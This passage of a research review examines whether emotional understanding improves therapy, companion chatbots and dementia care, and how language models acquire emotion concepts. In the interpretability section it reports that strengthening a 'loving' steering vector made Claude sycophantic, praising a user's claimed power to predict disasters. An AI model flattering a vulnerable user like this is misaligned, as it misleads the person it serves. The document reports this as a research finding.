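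The best evidence for the specific-ingredients side comes from CBT. Power and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, who found that therapist competence correlated with outcome at 0.24 across seven CBT studies, and at 0.38 for depression. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) had five raters watch two videotaped sessions per patient. Patients improved more when their therapist was better at that particular treatment.

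| What researchers measured | Correlation with outcome | Variance explained | Share doing better than the median client (top half / bottom half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist empathy (Elliott and colleagues) | 0.28 | 8% | 59% / 41% |
| Alliance (Flückiger and colleagues) | 0.28 | 8% | 59% / 41% |
| Competence, all therapies (Power and colleagues) | 0.17 | 3% | 55% / 45% |
| Competence, CBT for depression (Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues) | 0.38 | 14% | 62% / 38% |
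| Adherence, all therapies (Power and colleagues) | 0.06 | under 1% | 52% / 48% |

Power and colleagues suggest that competence matters more in CBT because CBT is hard to do. A therapist has to help the client question a painful thought while staying collaborative and showing empathy. So even the high figure for CBT doesn't clearly separate technique from understanding. Outcomes also may not improve steadily with competence. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study of CBT in which the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst, but there was no consistent trend overall.

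Manuals could still be useful despite the figures in the bottom row of the table. Therapists in clinical trials don't differ much in adherence, because researchers train them, supervise them and check their recordings. With so little variation, adherence could matter to outcomes without correlating strongly with them. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that few studies have measured CBT competence in ordinary psychiatric practice, where it probably varies more.

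The same problem applies to empathy. People who become therapists usually have a fair amount of it, and none of these studies included a therapist with no understanding of people at all. The 8% therefore measures how much differences in empathy between therapists matter, not how much of therapy's benefit would disappear if nobody understood the client. Treatments that leave out either the manual or the helper can help answer that second question.

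### Taking away the manual, or the helper

Non-directive supportive therapy is close to what a helper without a manual would offer. The therapist listens, reflects and encourages, but doesn't teach techniques. *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues, 2012) compared it with no therapy and with treatments such as CBT. The paper estimated that about a third of clients' improvement would have happened without therapy, about half came from support, and the remaining 17% came from specific techniques.

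Those shares are rough estimates. The half that came from support includes the effects of hope, attention and a regular appointment, so emotional understanding contributed at most about half. The advantage of specific techniques disappeared when the researchers took account of which therapy each study's investigators favoured. Still, the results count against the idea that technique produces nearly all of therapy's benefit, at least in depression.

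Self-help books and unguided online courses provide the explanations and exercises of CBT, with nobody to respond to the reader or user. *Computer-based psychological treatments for depression* (Richards and Richardson, 2012) compared computer programs with different amounts of human support. Programs with no support beat control conditions by 0.36 standard deviations. The figure was 0.58 with administrative support, such as reminders from someone who gave no therapy, and 0.78 with a therapist's support. Dropout fell from 74% with no support to 38% with administrative support and 28% with a therapist's support.

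CBT can help people without a helper, but most people who use it this way don't finish. But these figures come from different trials, and people who sign up for an unsupported program may differ from those who sign up for a supported one.

*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki et al., 2021) had better data, with individual records for more than 9,700 people in 39 trials. Guided courses did better than unguided ones by only 0.8 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after six months. People with mild symptoms did about equally well with or without guidance, while those with more severe depression benefited more from having it. An unguided course could be nearly as good for a man who is neglecting his dinners but otherwise managing, though it would be a poor substitute if he were seriously depressed.

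It isn't clear that guidance helps because the guide understands people's emotions. In *Internet treatment for depression*, Titov and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned people taking an online course to weekly contact with either a clinician or a technician. The technician could encourage them but not give clinical advice. Both groups improved by about the same amount. People may keep going mainly because somebody will notice if they stop, and a program that knows very little about grief could notice that a widower hasn't opened module three. But the technician was a person, and could presumably tell from a message whether someone was discouraged or just busy.

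*Responsible Relations* reports that clients in internet-based CBT rate the alliance with their therapist at least as highly as clients who meet their therapist in person, although therapists expect the online alliance to be worse. In Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275 across 23 samples (1,178 clients) of therapy delivered by internet, email, video or phone, almost the same as for face-to-face therapy.

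Unguided CBT also involves some emotional understanding, so it is a less pure test of technique than it looks. Experienced therapists usually write the books and courses, and they can anticipate that a reader will think "this won't work for me" and answer him on the next page. The reader supplies more understanding himself when he recognises his own feelings and chooses the chapter that fits. But he has no one to respond to him in particular and catch what he doesn't notice or won't admit.

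Some therapists would say that none of this bears on real therapy. In *Why AI Can't Replicate Psychotherapy*, Shedler accepts that skills training and guided self-help have their place but calls them "a different animal entirely". In the therapy he has in mind, patients gradually reveal things they would normally hide, which he thinks requires complete privacy. The self-help trials provide little evidence about that kind of treatment and are more relevant to products like Ash, which mostly offer help with everyday struggles.

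### Lay helpers with a manual

Much of the world has very few therapists, so health services have trained other people to deliver short, structured treatments. These helpers have a manual and ordinary human understanding, but no professional education in therapy.

The Friendship Bench began in Zimbabwe, where lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, meet clients on wooden benches in the grounds of local clinics. They teach problem-solving therapy, in which the client lists their problems, picks one and plans a practical step to take before the next meeting. Chibanda and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Primary Care–Based Psychological Intervention on Symptoms of Common Mental Disorders in Zimbabwe*, tested it in 24 clinics with 573 patients. After six months, about 14% of patients offered the therapy had symptoms of depression above the study's cut-off, compared with 50% of those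 who received usual care with some extra information and support.

Problem Management Plus, a five-session programme from the World Health Organization, teaches people to calm themselves with slow breathing, tackle practical problems, become active again and find support from others. Rahman and colleagues (2016) tested it with 346 distressed adults in Peshawar, a conflict-affected city in Pakistan. Three months after treatment, people who had seen a lay helper averaged 6.3 on a 21-point depression scale, compared with 9.3 for those who received enhanced usual care.

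These results show that a good manual, with some training and supervision, can turn ordinary people into effective helpers. They fit the specific-ingredients view fairly well, since the helpers had few other skills that a professional would recognise as therapeutic. But the results don't show that a manual can replace an understanding of people, because every helper already had that understanding.

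The trials also don't show how much the manual added. Neither had a group in which the same health workers only listened for the same number of hours, so the benefit could have come from the problem-solving, the company or both. The health workers also mostly came from the communities they served. A grandmother in Harare who meets a widower on the bench can probably guess, without help from a manual, who used to do the cooking, what his neighbours will think if he asks for help, and whether "I'm fine" is true.

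## Does emotional understanding help in companionship and nursing care?

The evidence about therapists applies only loosely to companion apps and care aids. The grandmothers on the Friendship Bench delivered a treatment, while a companion app has none to deliver and a care aid mostly does practical tasks. For a companion, the natural measure is loneliness, both at the end of a conversation and some weeks later. For a care aid, it is whether people get the right care, which can depend on someone noticing that they are frightened or in pain.

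### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked paid online participants how lonely they felt, gave them a 15-minute activity and then asked again. Among 54 people who chatted with an AI companion, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale. Among 46 who chatted with another participant, it fell about as much, from 38.4 to 31.3. It rose by 5 points among people who did nothing. It fell by 3 among those who watched YouTube, too little to rule out chance.

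Another group talked to the chatbot believing it was a person. Their loneliness fell by 10 points, but only 32 people were successfully deceived, so the extra 3 points may be noise. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, a primitive model by today's standards, and its personality came entirely from a short instruction to be creative, interesting and very talkative.

To find out why this worked, De Freitas and colleagues ran a later experiment with 1,381 people, comparing three chatbots that all used GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. One was a caring companion called Jessie, one was a formal assistant that would help with most things but offered no emotional responses, and one could only convert units, do sums and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a session with Jessie and by 2.1 after one with the assistant, but didn't fall with the third chatbot. People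 also rated how far the chatbot had made them feel heard, for example by seeing things from their point of view. Jessie scored 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of the 6.6-point difference between Jessie and the assistant, and it seemed to matter more than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

This supports the idea that feeling heard relieves loneliness but doesn't prove it, because a good mood could have improved both ratings, as in the alliance studies.

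The experiment is also limited because it varied expressed empathy while probably holding the system's understanding of the user roughly constant. The assistant ran on the same model as Jessie, so it presumably could work out what a user felt equally well, but its instructions stopped it from showing this. We therefore can't tell from De Freitas and colleagues' results how a system would do if it expressed sympathy without understanding what the user was going through.

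### Weeks and months

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie every day for a week. Loneliness fell by about 6 points per session on average. But from one day to the next, it fell at least as fast in a control group that only answered the questions as it did in the chatbot group. The chats brought relief each time, but there is little sign that the relief built up over the week.

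Longer trials have found similar results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 people chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or relationships. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

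Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the most informative of these trials. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that makes a model friendlier when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. They used it to create five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. More than 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others government policy.

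People who had a warm version felt more understood than people who had a cold one, by about 10 points out of 100. But after four weeks, the estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health, which included loneliness, was 0.04 and could easily have been chance. With intervals this narrow, Kirk and colleagues would probably have detected even a small benefit. People who talked about their emotions ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy.

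So a chatbot can make people feel understood for a month without making them less lonely or depressed. Two things weaken this conclusion for somebody like the widower. The participants were a cross-section of the population, and those who weren't lonely had little to gain. The warm versions were also chattier and more personal, which is different from being better at working out what someone feels.

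The results of a trial at the University of British Columbia are harder to dismiss, because its participants were at a lonely point in their lives. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that Sam did improve students' moods and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. If expressed empathy were the main thing that relieves loneliness over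 two weeks, texting Sam should have reduced it more than texting a student did.

Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot doesn't need theirs. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises another possibility, that a human partner can connect you to other people. Another first-year student might suggest lunch, for example. But not everybody wants a relationship that runs both ways. *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024) cites research from Japan in which some older patients preferred care from a robot because they didn't feel obliged to return the favour.

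These trials assigned people a fixed routine, but real users decide how much to chat. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, varying whether the chatbot used text or voice and whether conversations were personal. Voice at first seemed to help more with loneliness than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more were also lonelier at the end, but they had chosen to use it more, so loneliness could have led to the heavier use.

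In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed people for a year to try to separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries answered at least one of four surveys, and 979 answered them all. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Only the first link appeared on a broader measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. A slowly failing friendship could produce the same pattern if it led someone to turn to a chatbot in March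 and left them more isolated by July.

The studies show that expressed empathy helps for an hour or so, but they give little reason to expect a benefit after a month. Hardly any of the participants were like the widower, as most were students or adults of around 40. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author on the student trial, told UBC Psychology that companions might be more valuable to isolated older people, who have fewer chances to meet others.

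### When a missed emotion changes the care

Plenty of care work needs almost no emotional understanding. A device can remind a man to take his tablets at eight and message his daughter if the pill box is still shut. A hoist can lift him out of the bath. These jobs need machines that are reliable and safe.

The same jobs can become much harder when the person has dementia. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* is about helping someone move, for instance from a bed to a chair, when this has become a struggle. It uses a 13-item scale of resistance to care, which includes pulling away, hitting, crying and clenching the mouth. A lifting robot that responded to a stiff arm by applying more force could injure someone who was only frightened.

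Refusing food is a similar case. A woman who clenches her mouth shut at lunch may have toothache, feel sick, dislike fish, suspect that somebody has poisoned the food, or no longer want to eat at all. Toothache calls for a dentist, while no longer wanting to eat calls for a careful conversation with her family and doctor. A system that logs "refused" and repeats the prompt ten minutes later would treat every cause alike. Refused medicine raises the same problem, with the added danger that someone hides the tablet in her yoghurt and never finds out that it was making her ill.

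Sometimes people ask a routine question because they are upset. A resident might ask what time her husband is coming, though he died six years ago. Answering accurately may give her the news of his death again. She may be asking because it is getting dark and she doesn't recognise the room. If so, turning on a lamp and sitting with her would help more than information about her husband.

*Enhancing Empathy in Text-Based Teletherapy with Emotional State Inference* (Kearns, 2023) uses a definition of clinical empathy that suits these cases. Under this definition, the clinician has to understand the patient's situation and feelings, communicate that understanding and check its accuracy, and then act on it helpfully.

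### What robots have managed without it

The most common social robot in dementia care is PARO, a robotic baby seal. According to *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, PARO has sensors under its fur, recognises voices, responds to words it hears repeatedly and makes the sounds of a real seal. It cannot work out why the person stroking it is upset, so trials of PARO give some idea of how much a robot can comfort people without understanding them.

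Emotional understanding seems to help somewhat. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* cites a meta-analysis in which Ong and colleagues pooled 14 studies of PARO and similar devices, with 1,256 people. Agitation fell by 0.38 standard deviations, and positive mood and social interaction rose by 0.43 and 0.49. Depression, anxiety and quality of life didn't change significantly. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* also found no clear effect on quality of life in five studies with 472 people, although its estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a moderate benefit or some harm.

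Perhaps a soft object that responds to touch can calm people, while depression and anxiety have causes that somebody needs to find. The trials weren't designed to test this, and PARO's effects may instead be too brief to show up on those scales. Many of the early trials were also tiny. In one listed in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, nine residents used PARO and nine joined a reading group. Researchers also disagree about who benefits. *Effectiveness of digital technologies* describes a study in which people with milder impairment gained more, while *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that PARO seems to help more in advanced dementia.

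*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested the robot seal in six group homes, which offered it to residents either once or three times a week for a month. Among 85 participants, the burden on caregivers fell significantly in the homes that used it three times a week. Residents' symptoms also improved, but that could have been chance. Care workers can do other things while a resident is content with the robot, which is useful whether or not the resident's dementia symptoms improve.

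ElliQ, a table-top robot for older people at home, uses much more language than PARO, but the evidence for it is weaker. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* reports on 15 programmes in the United States and Canada that surveyed users after at least 30 days. Of the 278 people approached, 173 replied, and they had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, 80% of the 173 agreed that they felt less lonely with it. Fortune (2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Surveys like these need a comparison group, because even people without a chatbot became less lonely in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment.

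*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots* cites studies in which people found ElliQ's unprompted remarks intrusive, patronising or lacking in compassion. Such remarks are a hard test of emotional understanding because the robot has to judge whether the moment is right. A question like "Have you had your walk today?" can sound kind on most days but insulting on the anniversary of a death.

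*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers newer systems. In a two-month study of 60 older adults who lived alone, loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the half who had an AI care robot compared with the other half. With Hyodol, another care robot, the reductions in loneliness and depression weren't significant. Researchers in London and Osaka asked 25 people about a companion robot that uses a language model. The participants liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, poor turn-taking and shallow conversation. None of these studies compared a robot that understands emotion well with one that understands it badly, so they don't show whether emotional understanding helps.

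Kearns left the conversation to people and had an AI system suggest replies. Nurses and psychologists used text messages to deliver problem-solving therapy, the treatment taught on the Friendship Bench, to two virtual patients. The suggestions made the clinicians faster and improved their empathic accuracy. The patients were scripted, so nobody's health was at stake, but the arrangement has an advantage for nursing because a nurse can ignore the system if it misreads a patient.

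### What the clinical references contain

Nursing has a large literature on recognising distress in people who can't describe it. *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* used one of the best-known tools, the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) scale. An observer scores each of five behaviours 0, 1 or 2 and adds up the scores. A total of 2 or more suggests pain, and 1 is a warning sign.

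Suppose a nurse observes a woman of 86 with advanced dementia, first sitting in her chair and then getting up with help.

| Behaviour | In her chair | Getting up |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal (0) | Normal (0) |
| Negative sounds | None (0) | An occasional moan (1) |
| Face | No particular expression (0) | Frightened (1) |
| Body language | Relaxed (0) | Pushes the nurse away (2) |
| Consolability | Needs no comforting (0) | Settles when the nurse talks to her (1) |
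| Total | 0 | 5 |

Her score of 5 is well above the cut-off, and *Behaviour-directed interventions* would class it as moderate pain. A nurse who observed her only while she was sitting would have missed the pain. For this reason, *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* observed each patient both at rest and after movement. The scale takes about two minutes to complete.

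PAINAD lists the signs that experienced nurses look for, in a form that a new colleague can use the same day, but it doesn't identify what causes them. A woman who is in no pain but is terrified because a stranger has taken hold of her could also score 5. Pushing someone away counts as pain on PAINAD and as resistance on the scale of resistance to care. Comforting also affects the score, because a person who settles when somebody talks to her scores lower than one who can't be consoled. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* describes a pilot trial with 43 residents who had dementia and chronic pain. PARO reduced their observed pain and their use of as-needed medication, but not the pain that staff reported. It may have eased the pain, or it may have calmed people who were still hurting.

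Comparisons with other measures also give reason for caution. *Implementation of observational pain management protocol to improve pain management* reports a correlation of 0.68 between the Chinese version of PAINAD and a visual rating of pain, so the two share a little under half of their variation.

Other tools are meant to help staff identify the cause. *Low back pain in older adults* describes NOPPAIN, which nursing assistants fill in during tasks such as bathing, so the record includes what was happening at the time. *Pain in non-communicative older adults beyond dementia* describes another tool, for which staff watch for three days and note whether the signs fade after pain medicine, as a small test of whether pain was the cause. Staff also need a way to respond to the scores. *Implementation of observational pain management protocol* describes a trial in which nurses score residents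 every day for 12 weeks as part of a plan for managing their pain.

A language model could learn the rules of PAINAD from a page of text. Applying them is harder, because the system needs a camera and a microphone and must tell a grimace from a squint. PainChek, a phone app, already does part of this by analysing the patient's face, and the carer fills in checklists for the rest.

Guides for family carers contain more about people. The World Health Organization's iSupport, available online and as a printed manual, has 23 lessons in five modules on what dementia is, being a carer, looking after oneself, everyday care and changes in behaviour. The last module is the longest, with lessons on aggression, repeated questions, delusions, poor sleep and getting lost. It teaches carers to look for what set off a behaviour and to respond calmly without arguing about the facts. The module on looking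 after oneself borrows from CBT by having carers plan pleasant activities and practise replacing a thought like "she does it to annoy me" with a more accurate one.

iSupport contains a fair amount of emotional understanding, and a model trained on it should learn not to correct the woman who is waiting for her husband. But the manual was written for people who know the person they look after. A daughter whose mother gets up at four every morning and looks for her shoes may remember that her mother worked early shifts at a bakery for thirty years. The manual can prompt her to look for a reason, but she has to find it in what she knows about her mother's life.

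### Is there a manual for companionship?

Companionship has nothing like PAINAD, and it is unclear what an observer would score. The nearest equivalent may be a programme of friendly telephone calls studied by Kahlon and colleagues and cited by De Freitas and colleagues. Trained callers rang people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, as each person preferred, and loneliness fell over four weeks. Like the lay health workers, the callers could also draw on their own understanding of people.

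Companion chatbots do have written instructions, in their prompts. The prompt for De Freitas and colleagues' first chatbot gave it poor guidance, describing it as a companion that "can talk nonstop for hours". Li based Sam's design on principles from relationship science. Yet the first chatbot reduced loneliness and Sam didn't, probably because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness straight after a chat and Li measured it after two weeks. Better guidance might still help, but neither experiment shows that it does.

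O'Driscoll and Dechant, in *Processed Empathy*, argue that only something that can suffer and die can care about anyone, so no guidance could make a companion care. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that developers should judge companions by how much contact users have with other people rather than by how much they use the app. A manual written on that principle would have the companion encourage the widower to ring an old friend, and count it as a success if he then had less time to chat with the companion. A company that earns money from time spent in the app might not want to adopt such a manual.

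## Can a model learn about emotion from scientific or formal text alone?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. That would mean training one language model only on science and a matched model on all kinds of text, then asking both the same questions about people. The closest experiments suggest that current models get much of their grasp of emotion from ordinary human writing, and that formal methods can teach some parts of it, such as keeping track of who knows what. We don't yet know how much a model could learn about emotion from psychology and medical texts alone.

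### What next-word prediction rewards

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and tracking the writer's feelings makes that easier. Suppose a customer's email begins "This is the third time I've written." An angry customer will probably set a deadline, while an embarrassed one may apologise for the trouble. A model that registers the tone early will predict the rest of the email better. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, give this as the reason a model would represent emotions at all. Tracking grief can also help with prediction over longer stretches of text. A widow's letter might describe her garden for three paragraphs and break off at the roses her husband planted. A model that had lost track of his death would give that ending a very low probability.

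Understanding emotion helps a model much less when it predicts formal text. The next line of a proof depends on the lines before it, whether the mathematician was happy or miserable. Some formal text does express feeling, such as a programmer's comment begging colleagues not to touch a piece of code, but a model can predict nearly all of it without understanding emotion.

Psychology and medicine fall in between. They state facts about emotion, but mostly in technical language that the widower's message doesn't contain. A model trained on textbooks would have to connect a general statement about appetite after a bereavement to one man's remark that he has stopped bothering with dinner, with few examples of how such men talk. Its training data would also contain few replies to messages like his, so it might answer him in the style of a discharge summary. The gap between these texts and ordinary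 speech may be narrower than this suggests, because case reports and interview studies often quote patients directly.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion concepts inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each word of text. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text. The result for "afraid" was the "afraid" vector. It is the same kind of object as the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a companion warmer or colder.

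The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotion words. When a user wrote that his dog had died that morning, the "sad" vector became active although he never mentioned sadness. In another test, a user said he felt great because he had taken Tylenol and his pain was gone, and Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose. Just before the model began its reply, the "terrified" vector was much more active at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, than at 1,000. The widower's message also combines reassuring words with a worrying fact, though it is a milder case. The researchers also found a pattern for "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make someone angry.

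Similar emotions have similar vectors. The vectors differ mainly between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and this difference correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, and expect much simpler methods to show a similar structure in the emotion words themselves. A model could probably learn from a psychology library alone that grief is close to sadness and far from joy. The Tylenol example requires more than that, although pharmacology texts would supply the key fact.

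The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's internal activity while it chose between pairs of activities. They scored its preferences with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either activity, it would now choose the one it read with "blissful" added about 77% of the time, and the one it read with "hostile" added about 15% of the time.

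The effects on advice matter more for care. Strengthening "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. One test user believed his paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested he seal a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" strengthened, it called his ability a gift and encouraged him to paint hopeful scenes instead. So a model can represent emotion well and still give a vulnerable person bad advice.

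To find out where the vectors came from, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with the base model, which had been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The vectors' activity in the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Later training mostly shifted the model towards gloomy and reflective emotions and away from exuberant ones. The researchers conclude that the representations are probably largely inherited from pretraining. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), states this with less hedging and suggests that developers could shape a model's emotional responses by choosing its pretraining text.

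This is good evidence about the stage of training but weak evidence about the kind of text. Pretraining included fiction, forums and conversations, and very likely psychology papers. Nobody removed any of these to see whether the vectors would still form.

### Changing the training text

Removing or reweighting text is a standard experiment called a data ablation. *Dolma* (2024) explains that researchers change one decision about the training data, keep the model's design and training procedure the same, and compare the results with a baseline.

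Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant ablation in *Organize the Web*. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained models with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on different selections of 29 billion tokens. One selection used FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps pages with high educational value. The two tests that matter most here are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations.

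Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) wrote the second test, *SOCIAL IQA*, with the help of paid online workers. In one question, Alex has just made food and spills it all over the floor, and the model must say whether she will next want to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess. In another, Kai fetches Carson's tools because Carson can't reach them, and the model must say whether Carson feels inconvenienced, grateful or angry. Guessing gets a third of the questions right, and people get 84% to 87%. About a fifth of the questions are about how someone will feel, and many of the others need only practical common sense.

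| Training text | MMLU | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web pages (baseline) | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| Educational filter (FineWeb-Edu) | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Filter for text like chatbot conversations (DCLM) | 33.4 | 50.7 |
| Topics reweighted | 31.4 | 47.8 |
| Formats reweighted | 31.7 | 47.4 |
| Topics and formats reweighted | 32.7 | 49.3 |

The model trained on the educational filter's selection gained 4 points on academic knowledge and lost 2 on social reasoning, as you would expect if textbook-like pages teach less about people. The DCLM filter's results also seem to fit this explanation, since that filter keeps more comment sections and creative writing, and the model trained on its selection improved on both tests.

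But this is weak evidence. Social IQa has about 2,000 questions in each of its two held-out sets, so even if Wettig and colleagues used a full set, the sampling of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about one point. The bottom rows of the table also look noisy. Reweighting the topics lowered the score by 2.1 points and reweighting the formats lowered it by 2.5, yet doing both lowered it by only 0.6. If each change had really damaged social reasoning, the two together should have done at least as much damage as either alone.

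The models were also very weak. Guessing scores 25 on MMLU, and the best of them scored only about 9 points higher. On Social IQa, Sap and colleagues found that BERT-large, an early language model they trained for the test, got 45.5% right when given only the answers, without the situation or the question. Wettig and colleagues' models had less chance to learn such shortcuts, because they were given five worked examples rather than the 33,000 used to train BERT-large. But a score near 50 still doesn't require much social understanding.

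Finally, the educational filter selected web pages on all sorts of subjects, including health, history and politics, so it didn't produce a scientific corpus. This was a mild change, and we can't infer much from the two-point drop about a model trained on no novels or forum posts.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, came closer to a science-heavy corpus by accident. They wanted training text without copyright problems, which left them with many research papers, medical articles, code, patents, court decisions and government documents. Their models, which have 7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, were strongest on tests of academic knowledge and clearly weaker on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday common sense. PIQA is about physical objects, though, so the weakness may have more to do with daily life in general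 than with emotion. The corpus also contains old novels, chat logs and more than 470,000 hours of transcribed video, so the training text included plenty about people.

### What formal methods can teach

Mathematical training might also help by teaching a model to reason carefully about anything, including people. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared several kinds of mathematical training on tests of logic, science and common sense. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions lowered scores on most of the non-mathematical tests. Fine-tuning on long solutions, in which the model checks its steps and tries other routes, worked much better. After training on only 817 such problems, one model's score on a test of logical reading rose from 65.4 to 73.1. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also tended to improve scores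 on other tests.

None of these tests was social. The closest was WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. For example, it might ask, "Ann lent Beth her coat because she was cold. Who was cold?" After further pretraining on mathematical text, one model's score fell from 75.8 to 71.0 and another's from 64.5 to 63.5. The mathematical text may have displaced some of what the models had learned about ordinary life.

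The habit of checking could still help with the widower, because a model that considers several explanations before it answers is less likely to accept "I'm fine" at once. But it also needs the knowledge that loneliness, loose dentures and shortage of money are possible explanations, which it can't get from mathematics. The models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments started from general or coding models, so they could apply their new habits to knowledge they already had.

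Formal methods have done better with beliefs. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds stories out of actions such as entering a room, moving an object or watching in secret. Exact rules specify how each action changes the world and what each character believes about it. If Anne leaves the kitchen and Beth then salts the apple, the program records that Anne doesn't know. It can then generate questions with known answers, such as whether Anne knows that the apple is salted, or whether Beth thinks Anne knows. A search procedure finds stories that models get wrong, and a language model turns them into natural prose.

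Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on these stories raised its accuracy by 27 points on ToMi, an older test of the same skill. Sclar and colleagues found that the training stories had to require tracking beliefs, not just objects. They think such stories are rare in ordinary text, so a model may learn this part of theory of mind better from program-generated stories than from novels.

The program could represent that the widower's daughter doesn't know he has stopped eating dinner, and that he knows she doesn't know. It has no rule for whether he is ashamed of it, or whether she would be hurt to find out. Somebody could write such rules, but would have to get them from people. The Llama model had already been pretrained, so the stories improved its reasoning about characters it could already read about.

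### Practice with simulated users

A model can also learn from conversation, using feedback on how its replies make the other person feel. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to simulate users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 inferred the user's reaction and updated their mood score on a scale of 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues used the final score as the reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning on 500 such scenarios.

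The average final mood rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison. The small model's score on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both the training and the test, so some of the improvement may be skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3.

Wang and colleagues also tried training with more reserved users, who said less about their feelings and accepted fewer of the model's suggestions. The widower is probably more like them. After this training, the model scored only 66.4 on the standard test, or 19.8 if it didn't write out its thoughts before replying. The researchers suspect that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from such users to improve.

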